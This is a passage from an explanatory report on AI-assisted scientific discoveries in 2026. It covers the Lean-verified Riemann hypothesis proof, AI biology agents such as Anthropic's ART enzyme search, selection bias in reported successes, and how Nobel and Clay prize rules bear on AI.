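Its signs depend on whether a number leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and its zeros control how evenly the primes split between the two groups. The proof covers every function in this family. Many theorems in number theory, and some in computing, no longer depend on the assumption that this generalised version holds.

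Alpöge's result does not automatically extend to broader families of functions, such as those attached to more general number systems. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced an extension to two kinds of number systems. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* says an outside check confirmed that Axiom's Lean files build, but they rely on three additional assumptions taken from published theorems. Until someone confirms that these assumptions match the theorems, the extension has weaker support than Alpöge's result.

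### How far mathematicians understand it

Many early reports said a written version of the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge said on 23 November that the figure was a joke, and apologised. The code was enormous, and only one of its files contained comments, but its size is a poor guide to how much mathematics the argument needs. A community project found that the final argument made up 6.6% of the library, while the rest built tools for it, many of them missing from Mathlib.

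Volunteers who deleted unused code could remove only about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes how Sernau's team cut 99.5%. They expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it across file boundaries, and repackaged it. Claude wrote all the new code, while people gave direction and suggestions. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the short version takes one to two hours on an ordinary computer. When Sernau's team released the short version, no mathematician had read it in full.

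Rubinstein has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but cannot be very big themselves. As a simple example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 in size must be zero. In the proof, the two requirements restrict the objects so tightly that the error in the count of primes must be small.

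By 1 December, there were also two attempts to write out the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language, at 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the writing, and no independent person had reviewed either in full. Rubinstein's own longer account had reached 265 pages in late November and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Mathematicians therefore understand the general strategy and can follow some of the details, but they mostly rely on software for the conclusion.

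### The rival human proof

A second proof appeared within hours of Alpöge's. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a version of the hypothesis that covers an even wider family of functions. Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's 940-page draft online. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) calls it a separate study claiming to prove the problem, which overstates how finished the draft is.

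About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the argument that they found with the help of AI models. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* notes that on page 522 Masullo left himself a reminder to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. Masullo himself says the draft was not ready to submit. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, considers it credible and without major gaps, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

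Masullo and Conrad had planned to work on the draft for about another year and released it early only because of the announcement. It is promising but unfinished, and may still become a second proof, perhaps one that explains more than the first. No formal version exists that could settle whether the reported problems are serious.

### Importance, explanation and credit

Lean would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way it checks a trivial identity, so the number of verified theorems is a poor measure of their value. A result's importance can also change quickly. After OpenAI's release, several mathematicians worked on improving its limit of 7/8 for the zeros. Six weeks later, Alpöge's proof established 1/2, the best possible limit, and all the numerical improvements became special cases of it. The methods behind them may still be useful on other problems.

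Mathematicians also want a proof to explain why something is true. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, says Alpöge's release doesn't do this at all. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal calls it "garbled" and thinks Alpöge should have written an intelligible account before announcing anything. Conrad found it outrageous to publish a proof without fully understanding it.

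These are fair complaints about how Alpöge presented the result, but not reasons to doubt it. Publishing early also let others start simplifying the code at once, and within five days they had a version less than 1% as long. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) distinguishes between using a formal proof to make an argument clear to people as well as machines and using it only to certify the conclusion. The original release only certified the conclusion, and most of the work since then has aimed to make the argument clear.

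It is harder to tell whether the ideas are new. Keating says researchers who analyzed OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to combine. His first impression of Alpöge's proof was that it works quite differently. Combining known ideas can still be a discovery, as it often is when people do it, but someone has to understand the proof to judge how original the combination is.

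A formal proof also doesn't reliably record who had which idea. Steven Strogatz of Cornell thinks Alpöge played a central role in telling Claude what to explore, and compares the two to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. By Alpöge's account, the proof meets the looser standard for an AI discovery, which requires AI to supply the decisive idea, but not the strict one, because he chose the problem, found the approach and redirected the work when it stalled.

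Dividing credit between people can be just as contentious. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". According to Conrad, Masullo avoided AI partly because he feared that his ideas might appear in a model's proof without credit. The Clay Institute has not yet decided whether Alpöge's result qualifies for its prize, whose rules were written before such AI systems existed.

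### Did benchmarks or time horizons predict these results?

Almost nobody expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in 2026. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a resolution in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Professional-level forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, suggested "maybe 2050" only 35 days before Alpöge's note, when the quasi-Riemann proof was already public.

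FrontierMath gave little help in predicting whether AI could solve a famous open problem, because a model that answers nearly every question on a test could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. Epoch's open problems were closer to the real task, but two successes out of 68 would have suggested that a far more famous problem was well out of reach. The two results also came from different models, with different budgets and amounts of human guidance. Alpöge had six weeks, an unreleased model and the expertise to notice when an approach was promising.

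METR's chart doesn't apply directly because nobody had completed the task, so there was no human completion time to use. Masullo had worked on it for twelve years without finishing, which at 2,000 hours a year gives a rough minimum of 24,000 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon of 40 hours doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach that length around June 2029. Using the chart to predict when the proof would arrive would therefore have given a date two and a half years too late.

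If METR's curve is extended to 24,000-hour tasks, a model with a 40-hour horizon would still complete about 2% of them if the slope is 0.6, or about 0.17% if the slope is 1. Given hundreds of famous problems to try, it could be expected to solve a few. This is not a prediction, because the curve has no data near that length and METR's agents work without expert guidance. But it shows that a single spectacular success is weak evidence about the length of task a model can complete reliably.

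AI's progress on other open problems was the best warning of a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it gave forecasters good reason to put the odds much higher than Metaculus did. Between May and October, AI went from settling a somewhat famous conjecture to a claimed solution of a Millennium problem, and then to a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's August result was evidence for lower odds, however, since Claude had just attempted the hypothesis and failed.

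These results can't be extended to other kinds of work without further evidence, because little other work has a grader as reliable as Lean. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Evidence from 2026 is somewhat consistent with this, since the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed nearly four in five freelance projects a month before Alpöge's announcement.

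### What a list of successes leaves out

One valid proof is enough to show that AI can help solve an open problem, but to know how often AI succeeds, we also need the number of failures. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts come without a public list of everything its model attempted, so we can't calculate the model's success rate. To solve 722 problems, it would have had to try about 24,500 if it succeeded as often as GPT-6 Astra did on Epoch's Erdős set, but only 1,444 if it succeeded half the time.

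The published results also don't show how much computation each success took or how much people contributed. A company may run hundreds of agents on a famous problem but only one on an obscure problem. Mathematicians may choose problems that look solvable by AI, suggest methods, or drop manuscripts that seem dull. These are sensible ways to do research, but they mean the results shouldn't be read as a random sample of what AI can do in mathematics.

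Open problems also differ in difficulty. Some remain unsolved after generations of specialists have worked on them, while others are open because few people have tried them. A problem can also stay on a list because the editors missed the paper that solved it. Solving a hundred neglected problems could be useful, but it would be weak evidence that AI can solve a Millennium problem.

Epoch's Erdős set avoids most of these difficulties because Epoch fixed the problems and the budget in advance and counted the 66 failures. But its 68 problems all come from one mathematician and cover only part of mathematics, and a fixed budget may be too small for a problem that needs weeks of work. AI companies could also name the open problems they plan to attempt, then report every outcome, the computing cost and any human help. The August report's disclosure that Claude had failed at its original task is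 a small example of such reporting.

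## Discoveries that need laboratory evidence

A claim about a cell or a disease has to be tested on cells or patients, and no program can certify it the way Lean certifies a proof. Cells may need weeks to grow, and doctors may need a year to see whether a drug has slowed a lung disease. The results are also noisy. Two batches of the same cells can respond differently, an instrument can drift, and a drug can appear to work because the patients who took it were healthier to begin with. Biologists therefore rely on controls and repeated experiments, preferably in more than one laboratory.

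Slow feedback also limits how AI can learn. A laboratory may get a few dozen usable results in a month, while AlphaGo learned from millions of practice games. An AI system therefore has to make good guesses from published research, and someone then has to test which ones are right.

### Predictors and agents

News stories use "AI" for two very different kinds of program in biology. One kind, the specialized predictor, answers a single type of question. AlphaFold, for example, takes the sequence of amino acids that make up a protein chain and predicts the shape the chain folds into. Its developers trained it on structures that experimenters had worked out over decades. AlphaFold doesn't choose which protein to study or interpret the shape it predicts.

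The biochemist Jennifer Doudna's laboratory used AlphaFold2 in this way to look for unknown relatives of Cas13, a CRISPR enzyme that cuts RNA. Biologists usually search for related proteins by comparing sequences, but distant relatives can keep a similar shape long after their sequences have diverged. The Innovative Genomics Institute reports that combining AlphaFold2's predicted structures with older computational tools was key to finding the new enzymes.

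Other specialized programs design proteins. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes a platform that Doudna's team used to make a new version of TnpB, a tiny enzyme that uses RNA to find its target. The new version can bind to and cut DNA. In both projects, people chose the problem and the program supplied a prediction or design for them to test.

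An agent built on a general language model can take on more of the project. It can read the literature, propose a hypothesis, plan an experiment, run a program like AlphaFold and interpret the data. A predicted structure is rarely the decisive idea in a project, so recent claims of AI discovery in biology mostly concern agents.

### The enzyme system that Claude found

In spring 2026, Anthropic formed a biology research group with its own laboratory. The group published its first result, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, on 23 September 2026. It was looking for unknown systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists already use these enzymes in laboratory tests and genome engineering.

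Ordinary search programs collect relatives of a known enzyme and sort them by features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that these programs miss anything unusual outside those features. An expert reading the DNA might notice it, but the databases hold billions of sequences, too many for experts to read, and double in size every four years.

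Anthropic used about 950 agents running on Claude Mythos 5 for the search. According to Smartmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, they searched 1.94 billion clusters of similar proteins for reverse transcriptases with undescribed partner genes beside them. In 21 hours, they found more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, identified about 3,500 candidate systems and chose 20 for closer study. This work would take an expert weeks or even months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

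AI agents found a repeating DNA pattern that nobody had told them to look for. A supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA just in front of an unusual group of reverse transcriptase genes. The second agent read that stretch as plain text, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, and called it "spectacular" because the same short sequence recurred at regular intervals. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for the scientists.

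Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs mainly in phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Its repeats make it resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene editor.

| | CRISPR | ART |
|---|---|---|
| DNA between repeats | about 30 letters | 120 to 220 letters |
| Neighbouring genes | *cas* genes, such as the one for Cas9 | a reverse transcriptase and a partner gene of unknown function |
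| Product of the array | short RNAs | short RNAs |
| What the RNAs do | guide an enzyme to its target | unknown |

Two experiments provide evidence that ART makes short RNAs. Anthropic's team first reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers infected staphylococci with a phage called SA1. Fifteen minutes after infection, ART's short RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the RNA copied from the phage's DNA. The team then put the repeat array into the bacterium *E. coli* and found short RNAs there too, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. The array can therefore produce them without the rest of the virus.

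The team has not shown that the enzyme works, or that it uses these RNAs. Biologists could test this by purifying the enzyme, giving it the RNAs and seeing whether it makes DNA. They could also disable the gene in the phage and check whether this changes its infections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that ART might be a new gene-editing mechanism, but its usefulness for gene editing is speculation until someone does experiments like these.

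People performed all the laboratory work, so Anthropic's phrase "only high-level direction" describes the database search better than the whole project. The search is still impressive, because the agents noticed something their instructions didn't mention. The strict standard of the Nobel Turing Challenge would also have required the AI to design the experiments.

### The Copenhagen group's earlier work

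Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he found them in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had used the same 2022 infection data.

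Mestre had also worked with Claude for three years and uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he cast doubt on the claim that the AI made the breakthrough independently. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Mestre is moving his work to other companies' models.

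Even if Mestre found the system earlier, Claude may have found it independently. The agents' session records give Anthropic some support, since they show an agent reading the raw DNA and remarking on the repeats. Yoon and colleagues also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which explains how Claude could have spotted the array without having heard of it. But neither kind of evidence rules out that something in the training data made the agents more likely to look there.

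An outside auditor could search the training data for passages from Mestre's drafts. Anthropic could also repeat the survey several times with a model trained before he uploaded them. If that model also found ART, the drafts were not necessary for finding it.

Part of the system had already been published. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that described a reverse transcriptase in a giant phage called MarsHill and a neighbouring stretch of noncoding DNA. Anthropic added to this by recognising the repeats, connecting them with the partner gene and proposing that the three parts form a family of systems. Amodei has said that a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system. With several groups this close, human researchers would probably have published ART soon without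 Claude.

Mestre's finding about the RNAs isn't an independent replication of Anthropic's, because both groups analysed the same infection data. The *E. coli* experiment is new evidence, but it comes from one laboratory, in a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when Anthropic released it.

Biologists also disagree about whether the finding counts as a discovery. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute, said in remarks Anthropic released that it "merits further investigation". But Anthropic's claims angered some biologists, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. One biologist argued that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

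That argument is right about importance, but the search deserves more credit. Noticing an unexplained pattern is a contribution to science, and Claude found one among more than 200,000 genes in less than a day. But ART does not yet meet any of Nordén's criteria for a prize-winning discovery, because nobody knows what it does or whether it is useful.

### Google's AI co-scientist

Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a system of several agents built on its Gemini models, in February 2025. The agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, then refine the best ones. Two tests of the system show different ways a laboratory can check an AI's idea.

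In one test, the microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London asked the co-scientist a question that his team had already answered but not yet published. Some pieces of DNA travel between bacteria inside virus-like particles, and he asked how one family of them gets into many different species. His team's experiments had shown that these pieces of DNA build their own shells and attach tails from different phages, and the tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter. After two days, the co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was the same explanation.

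The system could not have copied the answer from a published paper. But according to New Scientist, its input included a 2023 paper in which the same team reported that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails to spread. The system still had to suggest that the tails come from phages of different species. Penadés said that the pieces of the answer had all been published separately and that the system put them together. Comparing the AI's two days with years of laboratory work is therefore misleading, because the AI started from much of what those years had produced and did not have to prove its answer.

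The other test was more demanding because the experiments came after the AI had made its suggestions. Gary Peltz of Stanford wanted to find existing drugs that might reduce liver scarring. The co-scientist suggested three types of drug that change which genes are active, and Peltz chose two other targets. His team tried the drugs on small clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs from two of the AI's three types reduced scarring, but the drugs aimed at Peltz's targets did not.

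This comparison is too small to show that the AI chose better than Peltz. If exactly two of the five options worked, an AI picking three at random would include both 30% of the time. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, also belongs to a class that earlier studies had linked to reduced scarring. The experiment supports treating the AI's suggestions as sensible leads, but drugs that work on laboratory tissue often fail in patients.

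### FutureHouse's Robin

Robin, which the nonprofit FutureHouse presented in May 2025, also used the results of one experiment to plan the next. Its task was to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina clears away debris from the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed a drug to make this layer clear away more debris.

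FutureHouse's researchers tested ten of Robin's suggested drugs on cells in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the data. One drug, Y-27632, made the cells take up more material. Robin then proposed an experiment to see which genes the drug affected, and suggested more drugs. In the next round, ripasudil, which acts on the same enzyme as Y-27632, had a stronger effect. The project took about two and a half months from initial idea to paper.

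Robin supplied the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analysis, so it handled more of the project than Claude did in the ART case. FutureHouse says nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before. Doctors in Japan already prescribed the drug for glaucoma, so the new idea was to use it for another eye disease.

The result is also far from a treatment. The experiments used cells in a dish, whereas the disease develops over years in an ageing eye. A trial would have to show that patients keep more of their sight, and faster data analysis cannot establish that in two and a half months.

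### Rentosertib in patients

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, has been tested in people as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Insilico's software ranked possible drug targets using data on gene activity and the scientific literature, and picked out an enzyme called TNIK. Other software then generated molecules that might block it. Chemists made and tested the molecules, and doctors ran the clinical trials.

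The main trial so far, which Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug. The trial mainly assessed safety. The share of patients with at least one adverse event ranged from 71% on placebo to 83% on the two higher daily doses. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

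The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. The 18 patients on 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres (95% confidence interval 11 to 186). The 17 on placebo lost an average of 20 millilitres (95% confidence interval from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76). Patients with this disease usually get steadily worse, so a gain is encouraging.

The difference between the two groups is 119 millilitres, but a rough calculation from their two intervals gives a range of about −10 to +250, so the trial is compatible with a large benefit and, just barely, with none. The best result among three doses also tends to overstate that dose's true effect somewhat. A larger and longer trial would have to confirm the effect.

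Of these cases, rentosertib is the strongest evidence that AI-led work can produce something useful, because the drug showed a promising result in a randomized trial in patients. It is weaker evidence of an AI's own insight, because researchers had already made TNIK inhibitors for work on cancer, and Insilico's scientists chose which of the software's suggestions to pursue.

### How success rates can mislead

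Each of these results began with many candidates. Anthropic announced one system from a shortlist of 20, and Robin's first success was one drug out of ten. Such selection is normal in science, but it makes a success hard to interpret without knowing how often simpler methods would succeed. If 10% of plausible drugs would pass a laboratory screen, a researcher who picked ten at random would have a 65% chance of finding at least one that passed. One success in ten would therefore be weak evidence that an AI chooses drugs well, though six would be strong evidence.

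When experts choose which of an AI's ideas to test, the results also reflect the experts' judgment. If a system makes 100 proposals, ten of which are right, and a laboratory can test only ten, choosing at random would yield about one success. If a scientist chooses ten that include five of the right ones, the AI appears to be right half the time, even though only one in ten of its proposals was right.

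Failures of whole projects are easier to find in medicine than in basic biology, because companies usually have to tell investors when a trial fails. BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 failed to relieve symptoms in a 2023 trial. Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, dropped a treatment for a blood-vessel disorder in 2025 after longer follow-up did not confirm promising early scans. Longer follow-up could also fail to confirm rentosertib's 12-week result.

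In a fairer test, the AI would rank its proposals before any experiment, and experts and a simple search program would make their own lists. A laboratory would then test the top choices from every list without knowing where each came from, and publish all the results. Peltz's comparison came closest to this, but five options were too few to show much.

### How much faster can experiments go?

Suppose a research project takes 36 months, six for thinking and 30 for experiments. If AI made the thinking instantaneous but the experiments stayed the same, the project would still take 30 months, so even an unlimited gain in intelligence would make it only 1.2 times as fast.

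AI and automation could reduce both the number of experimental rounds a discovery needs and the length of each round. Suppose a discovery takes 30 months, in ten rounds of three months each, and many of those rounds test ideas that turn out to be wrong. An AI that chose better experiments might reach the answer in five rounds. Automated equipment that ran overnight, prepared samples and repeated failed steps might then shorten each round to two months.

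| Change | Thinking | Experiments | Total | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 30 months | 36 months | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 30 months | 30 months | 1.2 times |
| Half as many rounds as well | 0 | 15 months | 15 months | 2.4 times |
| Shorter rounds as well | 0 | 10 months | 10 months | 3.6 times |

In this example, better choices save more time than the robots do, and they save money too. The Insider reports that Anthropic's laboratory is also studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human involvement. Hindustan Times notes that Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate equipment, with appropriate safeguards.

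The history of CRISPR partly supports this view. Japanese researchers noticed the repeats in 1987, but several groups saw only in 2005 that the DNA between them matched viral DNA. Two years later, experimenters showed that CRISPR protects bacteria against those viruses. Most of the delay came before that decisive experiment, while scientists lacked the idea and many of the viral sequences they needed to form it. An AI that read every new sequence as it appeared might have made the connection years earlier, but only after someone had sequenced the matching viruses.

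Better ideas and equipment can't shorten some parts of drug testing. Testing a 12-week treatment takes at least 12 weeks, and a trial for a slow disease must last long enough for untreated patients to get worse. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing TNIK to having a molecule ready for formal safety studies. More than four years then passed before the trial results were published. Even if AI had reduced the first 18 months to nothing, the total time to publication would have fallen by only about a quarter.

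AI could save far more time in medicine by avoiding failures. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so a company needs about ten attempts for each success. If better predictions raised the success rate to one in five, the company would need about five attempts, even if every trial took as long as before. Showing that AI has achieved this will be slow because it requires the final results of dozens of trials.

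## Scientific prizes and forecasts of AI winning them

Even after a drug succeeds in its trials, a prize for it may be decades away, because committees like to see what a discovery leads to before they honour it. Many forecasts about AI and the Nobel Prize leave out this delay and combine four separate events into one.

| Event | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People make a prize-worthy discovery with AI | A result of sufficient quality | Reached in mathematics, if the Riemann proof counts |
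| An AI makes a prize-worthy discovery autonomously | The same, plus a record showing that people didn't steer the work | No confirmed case |
| People win a major prize for work on AI or with it | A committee's decision | Happened in 2024 |
| An AI wins a major prize | A committee's decision and new rules | Has not happened |

The events in the table don't have to happen in the order listed. The Nobel committees had already awarded prizes to people for work on AI before the discovery forecasts discussed below appeared.

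### How the Nobel Prizes work

Each year the Nobel committees for physics, chemistry and medicine invite thousands of professors, academy members and past laureates to nominate candidates by 31 January. The committees disregard anyone who nominates themselves and keep the nominations secret for 50 years. Under the Nobel Foundation's statutes, each prize can go to at most three people for at most two pieces of work, and the work of someone who has died is not eligible.

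Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* notes that living people, organizations and institutions are eligible for Nobel Prizes. A prize to Claude would therefore need new rules. The science prizes have always gone to individuals, so awarding one to Anthropic or OpenAI would break with custom. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis couldn't win one.

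The two AI-related Nobel Prizes of 2024 went to people for the scientific advances behind AI systems, not for discoveries the systems had made. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the physics prize for early work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. In 1982, Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and can recover a whole pattern from a damaged copy. Hinton and his colleagues then used ideas from statistical physics to build a network that learns the typical features of its training data. Half of the chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, and the other half to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer.

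None of the three Nobel science prizes of 2026 was for AI. Hindustan Times' *Francis Halzen wins 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2026) reports that Halzen won for his part in detecting nearly undetectable particles called neutrinos from the distant universe, and that three scientists won the medicine prize for optogenetics, a way to switch nerve cells on and off with light. KSL's *Kagan and Soai win 2026 Nobel chemistry prize* (2026) reports that Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai won for showing how chemical reactions can favour one of a molecule's two mirror-image forms.

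Halzen won alone, although hundreds of scientists work on IceCube, the detector at the South Pole that found the neutrinos. A committee honouring a discovery by several hundred AI agents and a few scientists could follow the same custom and pick the person who conceived the project. The AI's contribution might then appear only in the background material.

### Why Nobel Prizes take so long

The table shows the wait for some recent prizes, counted from the result that best matches what the committee rewarded.

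| Work | Main result | Prize | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1982 | Physics 2024 | 42 years |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | Chemistry 2024 | 4 years |
| Porous metal–organic materials | 1990s | Chemistry 2025 | about 30 years |
| Optogenetics | 2005 | Medicine 2026 | 21 years |
| Neutrinos from the distant universe | 2013 | Physics 2026 | 13 years |
| Reactions that favour one mirror image | 1986 and 1995 | Chemistry 2026 | 40 and 31 years |

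The typical wait here is about 25 years, though each figure depends on the starting date chosen. In *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics*, Fattaruso (2026) traces IceCube to a sketch Halzen made in 1988, which would make his wait 38 years instead of 13.

No Nobel rule requires such delays. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered a superconductor in 1986, laboratories around the world quickly reproduced it, and the two won the physics prize in 1987. AlphaFold 2 was also confirmed unusually fast. Its developers entered it in a contest where programs predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so the organisers could score its accuracy immediately. Many biologists then used its predictions. An AI discovery that others could check and use this quickly might also win a prize within a few years.

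The chemist Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 prize for the porous materials, doubts that AI will shorten the wait much. He told Grove that it "naturally takes time" to develop an invention until its usefulness to society is proven. His team used to take three to ten years to create a crystal that captures carbon dioxide from the air. With suggestions from ChatGPT, the team took two weeks and three rounds of experiments to produce a more crystalline material than anyone had reported. But two weeks of experiments can't show whether such a material will capture carbon cheaply on a large scale.

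Yaghi also expects AI to change what counts as prize-worthy. Until now, he says, a new material with a magnificent property could open a large field and lead to a Nobel Prize, but AI will soon produce such materials in large numbers. A large increase in discoveries could make it harder for any one of them to win, because the three science prizes together can honour at most six pieces of work a year. If AI raised the number of discoveries that meet today's standard from six a year to 60, at least nine in ten would go without a prize.

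### The Nobel Turing Challenge

The biologist Hiroaki Kitano, chief executive of Sony AI, proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge as a research goal with a target date of 2050. An AI meets the challenge by making a discovery on a par with the best human research. It doesn't have to receive a Nobel Prize, so the committees' delays and eligibility rules don't affect the result.

The autonomy condition is harder to meet. The AI has to work "fully or highly autonomously", which the AI researcher Yolanda Gil, quoted in Scientific American, takes to include deciding which questions to answer, which experiments to run and which data to analyse. "Highly" leaves some room for help. The AI would probably still meet the condition if a technician loaded samples into a machine on its instructions, but probably not if a scientist told it that its approach wouldn't work.

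None of the 2026 results, including the Riemann proof and the ART enzymes, clearly meets this condition. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result may come closest. ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and that a few mathematicians coordinated the work without contributing as experts. But people had already singled out this famous problem as important and attached a prize to it, so solving it doesn't show that an AI can choose a question.

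### The Clay Institute's rules and the Riemann proof

Unlike the Nobel committees, the Clay Mathematics Institute has written a minimum wait into its rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets four conditions for a $1 million prize:

- A qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, has published the solution.
- At least two years have passed since publication.
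- Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.
- The solution answers the problem as the institute officially describes it.

If a solution meets these conditions, the institute decides whether to examine it in detail. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, and then makes the final decision. Mathematicians can't submit solutions to the institute directly.

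Alpöge's proof has already been checked for logical errors more thoroughly than most published mathematics, but the two-year waiting period for a prize hasn't begun. IBTimes Australia reported on 2 December that no journal had yet published a complete account that people can read. If a journal published one in December 2027, a prize could be awarded in December 2029 at the earliest.

The institute could shorten the first stage. Its rules let it relax its conditions on where a solution is published if experts advise that the published solution is likely to be correct, and the Lean checks would be strong grounds for such advice. The requirements of a two-year wait and general acceptance would still apply unless the institute changed its rules, which it is free to do. The institute has been slow even when a proof was widely accepted. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture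 online in 2002 and 2003, and the institute offered him the prize in 2010.

The Clay Mathematics Institute responded officially on 4 December with its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), which calls the announcement of a formally verified proof "a moment of enormous historic significance". The institute promises to follow the effort to understand the proof. It acknowledges that it wrote the rules when formal checking was much less developed, but maintains that their principles of correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding remain valid. It also still sees value in an unhurried evaluation.

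This emphasis on understanding matters because Lean checks only whether the proof is correct. The written rules require general acceptance and don't mention understanding. If the institute treats understanding as part of acceptance, the prize for a proof that everyone believes but few can explain may be delayed well beyond two years. Doing so would fit the institute's purpose in creating the prizes, which was partly to deepen human understanding of mathematics, but it would also make Alpöge's prize depend on how quickly other people can explain the work.

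The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has not ruled out an award. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes him as telling the BBC: "The conversations are ongoing. We haven't decided." HeadTopics reports that the institute's website has moved the Riemann hypothesis from "Unsolved problems" to "Active problems". That report needs confirmation because it also credits the proof to Michael Atiyah, who died in 2019. Even if the website has changed, the new label would mean only that the institute is following a proposed solution.

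### Who would receive the money

The Clay rules allow a prize to go to one person, or to several solvers or their heirs. They don't mention AI, and the word "heirs" suggests the institute had human solvers in mind. Alpöge could qualify under this wording, but his own account makes it debatable how much of the solution is his. If the institute can't decide who deserves credit, it may award no prize.

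The institute also considers whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it can include their authors in the award. Perelman refused his million dollars partly because the institute hadn't also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered essential to his own. Identifying the earlier work behind a solution is harder with a language model, since its training text includes much of the mathematical literature and it may use an idea without naming the source.

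The prize money for the Navier–Stokes problem may have no eligible recipient. ERR Novaator reports that OpenAI has said it won't seek the prize. The outlet values the computing and electricity at $10 million or more, at least ten times the prize. OpenAI's decision wouldn't prevent an award, since the institute doesn't take applications. But if the mathematicians involved only coordinated the agents, the institute might find that no person counts as the solver.

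Some mathematicians object to rewarding such work at all. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week, compares an AI-generated proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a great feat of engineering that has nothing to do with mountaineering. Her comparison is a good argument against giving AI a prize meant for human skill, but a weaker one about discovery. Climbers had already reached the summit of Everest, whereas Alpöge and Claude established something nobody knew to be true.

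### What forecasters predicted

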